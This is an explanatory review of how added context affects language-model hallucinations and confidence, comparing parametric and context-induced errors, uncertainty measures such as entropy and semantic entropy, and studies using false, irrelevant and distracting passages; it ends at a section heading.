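# Parametric and context-induced hallucination: how added context changes a language model's confidence in wrong answers

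## What are parametric and context-induced hallucinations, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of documents to continue a piece of text. People use it to answer questions, write summaries and write code. Some of its answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these errors hallucinations, though they disagree on how broadly the term applies. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error.

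These errors persist in capable systems. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and programming and checked the models' claims, mostly against the sources the models cited. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the check without web search, and about 30% still failed with it. Web search changes a model's context but not its weights, and a false answer can come from either.

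### From prompt to answer

A prompt first goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The tokens then pass through the layers of the network. What the layers compute depends on the weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. The last layer produces one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $a_i$ into probabilities:

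$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

A decoding rule picks the next token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it generates a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

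Take the question "In which year was Abraham Lincoln born?", and suppose for simplicity that each year is a single token and that only three years have any real chance. Logits of 10.0 for 1809, 8.75 for 1811 and 8.05 for 1843 give probabilities of about 70%, 20% and 10%. (The numbers are invented. The right answer is 1809.)

When the prompt contains only the question, those probabilities can depend only on the question and on what the weights retain from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. Putting a document before the question changes the distribution, even though the weights stay the same. This is an example of in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its prompt rather than from a change to its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applies this by searching for passages relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt before the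 model answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes a similar distinction between models that rely on their own parameters and models that use search engines or other tools.

Models still use knowledge stored in their weights when they are given added text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave leading models of that year, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, questions with passages that did not contain enough information to answer them. The models were still right 35–62% of the time, largely because they could answer many of the questions without a passage.

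### Two origins of a wrong answer

A parametric hallucination is a false answer that comes from the model's weights and appears without any added context. For example, a model might answer 1811 when given only the Lincoln question.

A context-induced hallucination is a false answer that appears, or becomes dominant, because of text added to the prompt. Suppose another model answers the question correctly without added context, but answers 1843 after someone adds a sentence saying that Lincoln's eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, was born in 1843. The wrong answer may already have been a less likely option before the text was added. In the invented distribution above, 1843 starts at 10%, so a passage that raises it to 60% induces the error by making an existing option dominant.

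In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) report how Qwen2.5-7B answered when asked who the president of the United States was. With no context, it answered Joe Biden, which was correct when its training ended. After a false sentence saying that one "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered Oliver Trump, with higher logits than before. Added text can also cause errors less directly. *HACK* (2025) changed the prompt, for instance by adding a scene about two students preparing for a hard general-knowledge exam, and induced errors on questions whose answers the models already held.

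A single before-and-after pair is weak evidence, since random sampling alone can flip an output, and assigning a cause takes repeated and controlled runs.

Neither definition requires the model to be confident. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, count only confident errors as hallucinations and put answers that openly express doubt in a separate class, because the doubt warns the reader. But when we are studying confidence, it is easier to leave it out of the definition and measure it separately.

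### What an error contradicts, and what caused it

Older classifications instead sort errors by what the output is checked against. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source text and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. For example, a summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019 is an intrinsic error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps both terms but redefines extrinsic as inconsistent with the training data, while intrinsic means inconsistent with the input. It also treats factuality as a separate problem. By its definitions, if a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, the model is out of date but has not hallucinated. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on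 Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with the real world or cannot be verified, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the instructions, the context or the answer's own logic.

All these categories compare the output with some reference, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes of such taxonomies in general, so they do not identify what caused the output. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, describe a prompt containing the claim that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the context. Its likely origin is the weights. Conversely, suppose a prompt contains the false sentence that Lincoln was born in 1822, and the model answers 1822. That output is faithful to its context, but it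 is a context-induced hallucination because it is false and the passage caused it.

Fan and colleagues use "in-context hallucination" to mean any answer that the supplied documents fail to support, whatever produced it. Their terms "in-parameter" and "in-context" are therefore not equivalent to parametric and context-induced, despite the similar names.

### Kinds of context

The Lincoln question can also serve to sort the texts that might stand in front of it.

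| Kind of context | Example passage | Does it supply an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Lincoln was born in Kentucky in February 1809. | Yes, the right one |
| Irrelevant | The Nile flows north through Africa. | No |
| Partly matching | Lincoln was 56 years old when he died. | No, the year of death is missing |
| Distractor | Lincoln's eldest son, Robert, was born in 1843. | No, the date is another person's |
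| False | Lincoln was born in Ohio in 1822. | Yes, a wrong one |

Joren and colleagues call a question's context sufficient if some answer would be plausible given the information in it, and insufficient otherwise. Insufficient context includes text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Facts that a reader would have to guess do not count. For example, a sentence saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. They deliberately left the correct answer out of the definition, because a working system does not have access to it. The false passage in the table is therefore sufficient by their definition. This means that errors from false passages and errors from passages without any answer are different phenomena, even though both are context-induced.

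Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages for questions from two standard collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and sampled 15 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b. They then examined the questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. For these questions, uncertainty stayed low on their logit-based measure, when ideally it would have risen, and its distribution became narrower.

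Insufficient context covers the three middle rows of the table, whose categories can overlap. Irrelevant context has nothing to do with the question. Partly matching context shares an entity, a topic or one needed fact with the question. For example, if the context gives Lincoln's age, a model whose weights hold the year of his death can work out the answer. A distractor is a passage that looks relevant but does not answer the question. The sentence about Robert is both a distractor and partly matching context.

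Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, treat distraction as a matter of degree. They instruct a model to answer from the passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE", and define the effect of a passage $p$ on a question $q$ as

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score of 0.9 means that the model would answer nine times in ten when given a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Some of the distracting passages were on a related topic. Others were written to place a wrong answer in a hypothetical story, deny it ("it is a common misconception that…") or hedge it with "may". Llama-3.1-8B's scores clustered near 0 and 1. Better search does not solve the problem, because the irrelevant passages that search systems ranked highest were also the most distracting.

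### Measures of confidence

Confidence can mean any score of how strongly a model favors an answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 such scores. Some authors use "uncertainty" as the opposite of confidence. Others apply "confidence" only to a single answer and "uncertainty" to the whole distribution of possible answers.

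The simplest score is the maximum token probability, the share that goes to the leading token. In the Lincoln example it is 0.70. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three entropy terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.16 bits. With three options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often average the entropy over the tokens.

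Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has the largest share. If 1809 and 1843 exchanged shares, the entropy would still be 1.16 bits, but a wrong answer would be on top. The two scores can also disagree about whether a model has become more confident. If it moves from an even split between two answers to a distribution of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which indicates more confidence, but its entropy also rises, from 1 bit to 1.37, which indicates less.

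Zhou and colleagues use a third quantity, which treats the logits as amounts of evidence. Their epistemic uncertainty over the top $K$ tokens is $K / \sum_k (a_k + 1)$. Adding 10 to each of the three Lincoln logits halves this score, from 0.10 to 0.05, but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Token-level scores also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from the Oxford group OATML, describes sampling about five answers to the same prompt, grouping those that share a meaning, adding up the probabilities within each group and computing the entropy over the groups. A simpler variant counts the answers instead of adding their probabilities. For example, suppose the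 five samples are "1809", "In 1809", "The year was 1809", "1811" and "1843". All five strings differ, so their entropy is 2.32 bits. Sorting them by meaning gives groups of three, one and one, which lowers the entropy to 1.37 bits.

Answers can be grouped incorrectly. In one of OATML's examples, answers with a full date and answers with only the year were put in separate groups. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy does not detect errors the model learned firmly in training. A model that has learned a false date this way will repeat it in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be zero.

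Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, as a phrase or a number. Joren and colleagues obtained it from proprietary models by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A related measure, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

A model can state 90% confidence in an answer even when its sampled answers disagree. Suppose it produced the five Lincoln answers above in separate runs, three of which were 1809. In one of those three runs, a user then asks how sure it is, and it replies "90%". The model samples this reply from a distribution over possible responses to the follow-up question, which is separate from the distribution that produced the years. Nothing in decoding makes the stated confidence match the share of samples that gave 1809, and the follow-up prompt includes none of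 the different years from the other runs. Training may bring the two measures into line, but how well it has done so must be tested for each model.

### Judging a measure

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its actual rate of correct answers. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, we group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% and gets 55 right, the gaps are 20 and 5 points and the error is 12.5 points. The calculation needs confidence scores on a probability scale, so it can't use raw entropy.

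AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks answers, not whether the model is calibrated. In error detection, it is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every right answer and 89% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 even though it is badly calibrated. The direction of the ranking can differ between studies. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) ranks wrong answers by confidence instead of uncertainty, so a value above 0.5 in that paper means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

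The choice of measure changes the results. Zhou and colleagues found that for Gemma3-12B, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a higher AUROC than P(True) on trivia questions (0.806 against 0.631) but a lower one on mathematics (0.683 against 0.779). Agnimo and colleagues, who studied older and smaller models (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied by task.

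### The puzzle

Adding text that doesn't contain the answer can change a model's confidence, but reports disagree on the direction. In a single example, Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a neutral line that only told it to think about who had won the 2024 election. The logits spread out, and the model replied that it did not know. *Anchored Confabulation* reports a change in the opposite direction. With one piece of partial evidence in the prompt, wrong answers scored as more confident than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.656 over 160 questions. That confidence score was based on the wording of the answers, specifically the rate of hedging phrases and the density of names.

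The difference between these two measures could explain some of the disagreement between the findings, but not all of it, because *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports both increases and decreases in a single measure, predictive entropy, in RAG. Attention heads that copy earlier text lower the entropy when they support the correct answer, but they also activate neurons that raise it.

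## How can one tell whether the context or the weights caused a wrong answer?

The basic test is to ask a model the same question with and without the added text and compare the answers. The weights are the same in both runs, so if the rest of the prompt is also the same, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the added text.

Because sampling is random, each condition needs several answers. If a model gets a question right half the time, whatever text comes before it, one answer from each condition has a 25% chance of looking like a context-induced error. Zhou and colleagues sampled 15 answers per condition and called a question mostly right if more than 60% were correct and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. Under that rule, such a question has only about a 2% chance of going from mostly right to mostly wrong by luck.

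### Four possible outcomes

| Without the text | With the text | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Something in the new prompt caused the error | Whether it was the passage or the instructions around it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The error is parametric, if the wrong answer stays the same | Where a different wrong answer came from |
| Wrong | Right | The text helped | Whether the weights lacked the answer or the model failed to retrieve it |
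| Right | Right | There is no error to explain | Whether the model used the text at all |

An answer that goes from right to wrong when a passage is added is the clearest sign of a context-induced hallucination. But experimenters often change more than the passage. They may also tell the model to answer only from the document, and that instruction could be partly responsible for the error. A fairer comparison varies only the passage. Deleting one sentence at a time can then show which part of the passage matters. A clean result shows only that this model would not have made the error without the passage. The weights may still have played a part, since another model might have ignored the same passage.

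When a model answers wrongly both with and without a passage, comparing the two answers helps identify the cause. If it gives 1811 as Lincoln's year of birth both times, the error is parametric and the passage failed to correct it. If it gives 1811 on its own and 1843 after a passage about his son, the passage has induced a new error. Accuracy is zero in both conditions, so researchers who record only whether each answer is right or wrong will miss the new error.

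A change from a wrong answer to a right one when a passage is added is also ambiguous. The passage may have supplied knowledge the model lacked, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret the change, or it may have helped the model retrieve something its weights already held. If the passage is insufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, at least part of the answer must have come from the weights or a lucky guess.

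If the model answers correctly both with and without a passage that contains the answer, comparing the two answers can't show whether it used the passage or its weights. Changing the answer in the passage would help. If the date is changed from 1809 to 1822, a model that still answers 1809 is relying on its weights, and one that switches to 1822 is following the passage. Researchers can also look inside the model, for instance at how much attention it gives to the passage.

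### Does the model know the answer?

The comparison depends on the run without context, where a right answer could be a fluke. *HACK* therefore uses a stricter check. The researchers put three example questions with answers before each question and collected six answers from the model. One came from greedy decoding and five from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely tokens more than the model's unadjusted probabilities do. They treated a question as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did.

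They tested three open models from 2024: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. By this standard, each model knew about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and didn't know roughly 30%. On Natural Questions, which comes from Google searches, the models knew 31–35% and didn't know 60–64%. Few questions fell in between, so the two groups are fairly easy to separate. But a question can pass the check even when the model's knowledge isn't firm. If the greedy answer is right and 90% of sampled answers are too, the question still has a 59% chance of passing.

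Next, the researchers changed the prompts for the known questions, without adding a passage to any of them. Some prompts asked for accurate answers, some imitated a particular kind of speaker and some resembled ordinary requests. Others used the exam scene with the two students, including deliberate spelling mistakes. The models now got about 4–6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7–14% of the known Natural Questions. For example, Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" after an instruction to be fully correct and factual.

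The exam scene was meant to put pressure on the models by suggesting that the student answering was the weaker one and needed only to pass. It produced at most 2.7 percentage points more errors than the plain requests for accuracy, so most of these errors evidently don't require pressure. Another possible cause of the errors is that the new prompts contained one example question instead of three. Repeating the test with one example and no other change would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

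#### Checking the check

To test whether their two groups differed in knowledge, the researchers used steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then added the difference to 48 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another). Since the vector supplies no facts about a new question, it should help mainly when the weights already hold the answer.

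On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the division as a whole, but steering can't confirm the label on any single question, because it failed to correct most errors even in the known group. The small gains in the unknown group could mean that the six-answer check misses some knowledge. *HACK* acknowledges that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

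The labels also have to be specific to each model. When two models both knew the answers, the sets of questions they got wrong under changed prompts overlapped very little, with a similarity of 0.09–0.16 (1 means identical sets). A list of questions that expose context-induced errors in Llama would therefore be a poor guide to those in Gemma.

#### Confident errors despite knowledge

*HACK* measures confidence in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the figure was 39.6% by token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy.

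Some wrong answers will land above almost any confidence cut-off, so these percentages could be noise. To test this, the researchers checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different prompts. When confidence was measured by token probability, Mistral's sets of confident errors on Natural Questions overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. This suggests that the confident errors are a stable group. Confident errors also appeared in the larger Gemma-2-27B, at similar levels of confidence.

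These results mean that you can't tell from a model's confidence where an error came from. In these cases, the model was confidently wrong under one prompt but had given the right answer six times out of six under another, so a confident wrong answer doesn't have to come from a false fact learned in training.

### What false passages do

Zhou and colleagues studied passages that supply a wrong answer, which the added text in *HACK* didn't do. They drew 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and compared models' answers with no context, correct context and false context. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the false passages and also judged whether the models' answers were correct.

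The share of right answers per question clustered near 100% with correct passages and near zero with false ones, and was more spread out without any passage. Logit-based uncertainty stayed low on the questions that went from mostly right to mostly wrong, though the degree varied by model. Gemma3-12B had the lowest and narrowest distribution of uncertainty scores, while the average for Fanar1-9b changed only modestly. The paper presents these changes as density curves, which show the shape of the shift but not how many questions flipped.

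Correct passages also lowered uncertainty, so a low uncertainty score after adding a passage could mean that the model has found the right answer or that it has accepted a false one.

The example of the invented president "Oliver Trump" shows how much the choice of measure matters. Zhou and colleagues list the logits of five candidates for Qwen2.5-7B's first answer token under each prompt. The last two columns below are calculated from those logits, and the probabilities assume that the five tokens are the only options.

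| Context | Leading token | Its logit | Its probability | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe" | 30.62 | 98.4% | 0.045 |
| False sentence | "Ol" (the start of "Oliver") | 45.28 | Over 99.99% | 0.033 |
| Neutral line | "I" (the start of "I don't know") | 23.25 | 87.0% | 0.051 |

The false sentence raised the leading logit by almost half and cut epistemic uncertainty by about a quarter. But the leading token's probability could hardly rise, because it was already above 98%. Someone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the model had swapped one nearly certain answer for another. The 87% in the third row is the model's confidence in starting a refusal, not in the name of a president.

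#### How strong is this evidence?

The instructions in the main experiment differed between conditions. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models no context, they asked for a direct and concise answer. When they gave context, they told the models to use only the facts in the sources, to cite them, and to say "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. A model that repeats a false passage under those instructions is doing what the prompt asks. The right-to-wrong changes therefore show that false passages can override a model's own answer when the prompt requires it to rely on them, but not how often this would happen if the prompt allowed the model to contradict them.

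The uncertainty score has a related problem. For each answer, it averages the ten lowest token-level scores, so it reflects the parts of the answer where the model was most certain. If answers with citations were longer, those ten scores would have been drawn from more tokens, which alone could lower the average. Zhou and colleagues examined other uncertainty scores but focused on this one because it showed the clearest differences between conditions.

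They repeated the experiment on Natural Questions with gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its uncertainty stayed relatively stable when false passages made its answers wrong. They interpret this as a sign of better calibration, but it also means a user can't tell from the model's uncertainty that an answer has become wrong.

Internal activations may carry more information than these scores. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, a probe on the final token reached an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.642 for the best score without a probe. But a probe that detects a wrong answer doesn't identify its cause. Zhou and colleagues also compared the probes on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics,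 not on the two collections for which they had created false passages.

### How should uncertainty respond to a document?

Uncertainty should ideally rise when a passage misleads a model. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) turned such expectations into five rules, which they call axioms. Each rule compares the uncertainty of a model's answer with and without a document. The rules assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself.

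The table gives the rules along with one set of results, for semantic entropy in Llama2-chat 7B. The questions come from PopQA, a collection that includes many little-known people and things. The first four rows use relevant documents and the fifth uses irrelevant ones. (The values come from a variant of semantic entropy that isn't on the same scale as the bits used earlier.)

| Axiom | What happens to the answer | Uncertainty should | What it did |
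|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same, and the document supports it | Fall | Fell, 4.68 to 3.11 |
| 2 | Stays the same, and the document contradicts it | Rise | Fell, 4.39 to 4.11 (not statistically significant) |
| 3 | Changes from a contradicted answer to a supported one | Fall | Fell, 4.88 to 3.05 |
| 4 | Changes from a supported answer to a contradicted one | Rise | Fell, 4.83 to 3.69 |
| 5 | Stays the same, and the document is irrelevant | Stay about the same | Rose, 3.90 to 4.32 |

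Axiom 4 covers the right-to-wrong cell of the basic test. In this case, the document contains the correct answer, but the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one and becomes more certain on this measure.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, including predictive entropy, semantic entropy, versions of both that give more weight to the tokens carrying the meaning, and three scores based on the similarity of ten sampled answers. None satisfied all five axioms. The measures mostly satisfied Axioms 1 and 3, where uncertainty should fall, and failed Axioms 2 and 4, where it should rise. One would expect this pattern if adding a document tends to lower the scores regardless of its effect on the answer.

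The failures varied by question. With Llama2-chat on Natural Questions, predictive entropy moved in the right direction for 48% of questions under Axiom 2 and 51% under Axiom 4. One of the similarity-based scores did so for only 13% and 24%, respectively.

In their main analysis, Soudani and colleagues treated right answers as supported by the document and wrong answers as contradicted by it, without checking what each document said. This is reasonable if the document contains the answer, but a search engine may return one that doesn't. When they instead used a language classifier to compare the answer with the document, Axioms 2 and 4 still failed.

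#### The irrelevant document

Axiom 5 matters for finding the cause of an error because, if irrelevant documents can lower a model's uncertainty, a fall in uncertainty isn't good evidence that the model used the document it was given.

Irrelevant documents lowered Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy across all PopQA questions from 4.86 to 4.37. But semantic entropy rose on the questions where its answer stayed the same, as the table shows, so the overall fall must come from questions where the answer changed. The questions with unchanged answers had started with lower uncertainty than average. On TriviaQA, by contrast, irrelevant documents raised the average predictive entropy of both models.

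For Llama2-chat, only the two meaning-weighted scores came close to satisfying Axiom 5, and not on every dataset. For Mistral, every score satisfied the axiom on PopQA, but not on TriviaQA or Natural Questions.

All of these before-and-after comparisons changed the prompt's wording as well as adding a document, and the wording alone could have changed the scores. With a document, Soudani and colleagues limited the answer to ten tokens and invited the model to use either the document or its memory. Without one, they only asked the question. Comparing relevant with irrelevant documents avoids this problem because the wording is the same for both. On PopQA, Llama2-chat's semantic entropy was 4.37 with irrelevant documents and 3.19 with relevant ones, so the document's content did make a difference.

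#### A correction that depends on true documents

Soudani and colleagues also proposed a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score $U$ by a factor based on the axioms:

$$U_{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_1 - k_3 R_2)\,U$$

$E$ measures whether the answers with and without the document agree. $R_1$ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ does the same for the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. In the best version, the constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

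Suppose a model gives the same answer both times. If the document fully supports that answer, the factor is 1.20 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.90 = 0.20, which cuts the uncertainty by 80%. If the document doesn't support it at all, the factor is 1.15, which raises the uncertainty by 15%. Most of the correction therefore depends on whether the document supports the final answer. The correction improved the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama2-chat from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions.

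But if the document is false, the correction would make a context-induced error look more certain. A model that switches its answer from 1809 to 1822, the year given in a false passage, would have $E = 0$, $R_1 = 0$ and $R_2 = 1$, which gives a factor of 0.30. Soudani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that documents are true. In practice, someone would have to check the document first.

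### Measuring the difference in entropy

Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the difference in uncertainty itself as evidence of whether a passage influenced the answers. They sample ten answers to a question $q$ on its own and ten more with a passage $c$, then group each set by meaning. The measure is the entropy of the first set minus the entropy of the second:

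$$\Delta H = H(K^{(q)}) - H(K^{(c,q)})$$

$K^{(q)}$ and $K^{(c,q)}$ are the groups of answers without and with the passage. A large positive difference means the passage made the answers more consistent.

A difference near zero can mean either that the model could already answer correctly without the passage or that it was uncertain and the passage didn't help. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the first case with the question of which coastline Southern California touches, where the answer is "Pacific" with or without the passage. They illustrate the second with a question about a major export of the Normans. Given a passage that mentioned "fighting horsemen", a model gave scattered answers such as "armor", "horses" and "knights".

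To separate these cases, they add a second measure, the similarity of all 20 answers pooled together. The pooled answers agree if the model has learned the answer, but not if it was uncertain throughout.

The Lincoln question shows how the two measures work together and where they have problems. In this invented example, an unsure model gives 1809 five times, 1811 three times and 1843 twice. The last column shows a simplified version of the second measure, the share of all possible pairs of the 20 answers in which the two answers differ.

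| Situation | Without the passage | With the passage | $\Delta H$ (bits) | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm knowledge | 1809 every time | 1809 every time | 0 | 0% |
| Passage not used | Unsure | Equally unsure | 0 | 65% |
| True passage helps | Unsure | 1809 every time | 1.49 | 43% |
| False passage replaces a firm answer | 1809 every time | 1822 every time | 0 | 53% |
| False passage replaces an unsure answer | Unsure | 1822 every time | 1.49 | 69% |

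The fourth row shows a third way to get an entropy difference of zero, and the most important one for context-induced hallucination. The passage has completely changed the answer, but the model is as consistent as before, so the difference is zero. The second measure does register disagreement, but its value isn't far from that of an unused passage. Reading the answers distinguishes the two cases, because they change from 1809 to 1822 in the fourth row but stay the same when the passage is unused. The entropy difference is also the same whether an unsure model settles on the right answer or a false one.

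Yuan and colleagues designed their method to estimate confidence, not to identify causes. It uses a small trained network to combine the two measures into one score. They compared this score with six others on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B, using five sets of questions, and it had the highest AUROC every time. On biomedical questions, for example, it reached 0.936 for Llama, compared with 0.901 for the best alternative, and 0.794 for Qwen, compared with 0.677.

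The second measure accounted for much of this performance. Without it, Llama's AUROC on a collection of educational questions fell from 0.957 to 0.763. Yuan and colleagues attribute its value to the models' ability to answer some questions without a passage. The entropy difference is least informative for those questions. They chose questions that the accompanying passages could answer, so these tests didn't cover the false passages in the last two rows of the table.

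## When does text that lacks the answer make a model less confident?

A single passage can leave a model less sure of its answer than it was without one. This may seem to contradict a standard theorem of information theory, but the theorem only rules out an increase in uncertainty on average over many possible passages.

### Why one passage can raise entropy

Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $X$ the text that someone reads before answering. Then

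$$H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\, H(Y \mid X = x) \le H(Y)$$

The sum is the average entropy that remains after reading a text $x$, with each text weighted by its probability. This average can't exceed the entropy before reading, but the entropy after reading a particular text can.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that Lincoln was born in 1809 and a 10% chance that he was born in 1811, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. She is about to read a biography that has an 80% chance of confirming 1809, which would reduce her entropy to 0 bits. There is a 20% chance that it will instead describe a dispute among historians, after which she would give each year a 50% chance and her entropy would be 1 bit. On average, reading the biography will lower her entropy to 0.2 bits, but there is a 20% chance that it will more than double it.

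The theorem may not hold for language models, even on average. It assumes that the beliefs before reading equal the weighted average of the beliefs after reading, as they do here (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%). A network's answers with and without a passage don't have to meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that each text turns up as often as its probability implies. An experimenter who tests only misleading passages breaks this assumption by picking the texts most likely to raise the entropy.

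Irrelevant text carries no information about the answer, so it leaves an ideal reader's entropy over the possible answers unchanged. For example, a sentence about the Nile shouldn't make anyone more or less confident in an answer about Lincoln.

Even relevant documents don't reliably raise a model's confidence. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compared the average log-probability of a model's output tokens with and without relevant documents, on questions the model answered correctly both times. The documents raised this average significantly in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions, it tended to be lower with the documents for Gemma 3 27B and a Llama 4 model.

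### A simple mixture of memory and text

A toy model helps to show which passages raise entropy. Imagine that a model draws its answer from the passage with probability $w$ and from memory otherwise:

$$p(\text{answer}) = (1-w)\,p(\text{memory}) + w\,p(\text{context})$$

This is an illustration, not a claim about what transformers compute. In the examples below, $w$ is 0.5.

Suppose a model's memory assigns probability 0.9 to one wrong answer and 0.1 to another, and the passage suggests two new candidates equally. Weighting memory and passage equally gives the four answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.73 bits. The model is less confident, but its top answer hasn't changed, so greedy decoding would repeat the parametric hallucination. Sampling would produce one of the passage's candidates half the time.

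Now suppose the model's memory gives ten answers equal probability and the passage puts all of its probability on one of them. That answer gets 0.55 and the other nine get 0.05 each, so the entropy falls from 3.32 to 2.42 bits.

Whether confidence rises or falls therefore depends on how firm the model's memory was and how many candidate answers the text offers. The table adds two variations on these cases.

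| Memory | What the passage suggests | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (0.9 and 0.1) | One new answer | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Firm (0.9 and 0.1) | Two new answers | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| Flat over ten answers | One of the ten | 3.32 | 2.42 |
| Flat over ten answers | Ten new answers | 3.32 | 4.32 |

In this model, entropy can fall only if the passage's distribution has lower entropy than memory's, because a mixture never has less entropy than the weighted average of its parts. Real networks don't have this constraint, because their components add to the logits, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. If two sources each give one answer 70% and the other 30%, averaging leaves the first at 70%, but multiplying and rescaling raises it to about 84%.

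Some of the data fit the toy model. When Soudani and colleagues gave Llama2-chat irrelevant documents with PopQA questions, the answers it kept had started out more certain than the rest and became less certain on average, while the rest became more certain. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, though, since questions with an unusually low score on one noisy measurement tend to score higher on the next.

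Other data don't fit a constant $w$. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that a search had returned. Accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most RAG methods on two datasets, but not on a third, where the underlying model already did well without documents. With $w$ fixed at 0.5, a model should lose the most certainty when it remembers the answer firmly. Perhaps models give less weight to the text when they know the answer, although the three datasets may differ in other ways too.

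### From zero to ten distractors

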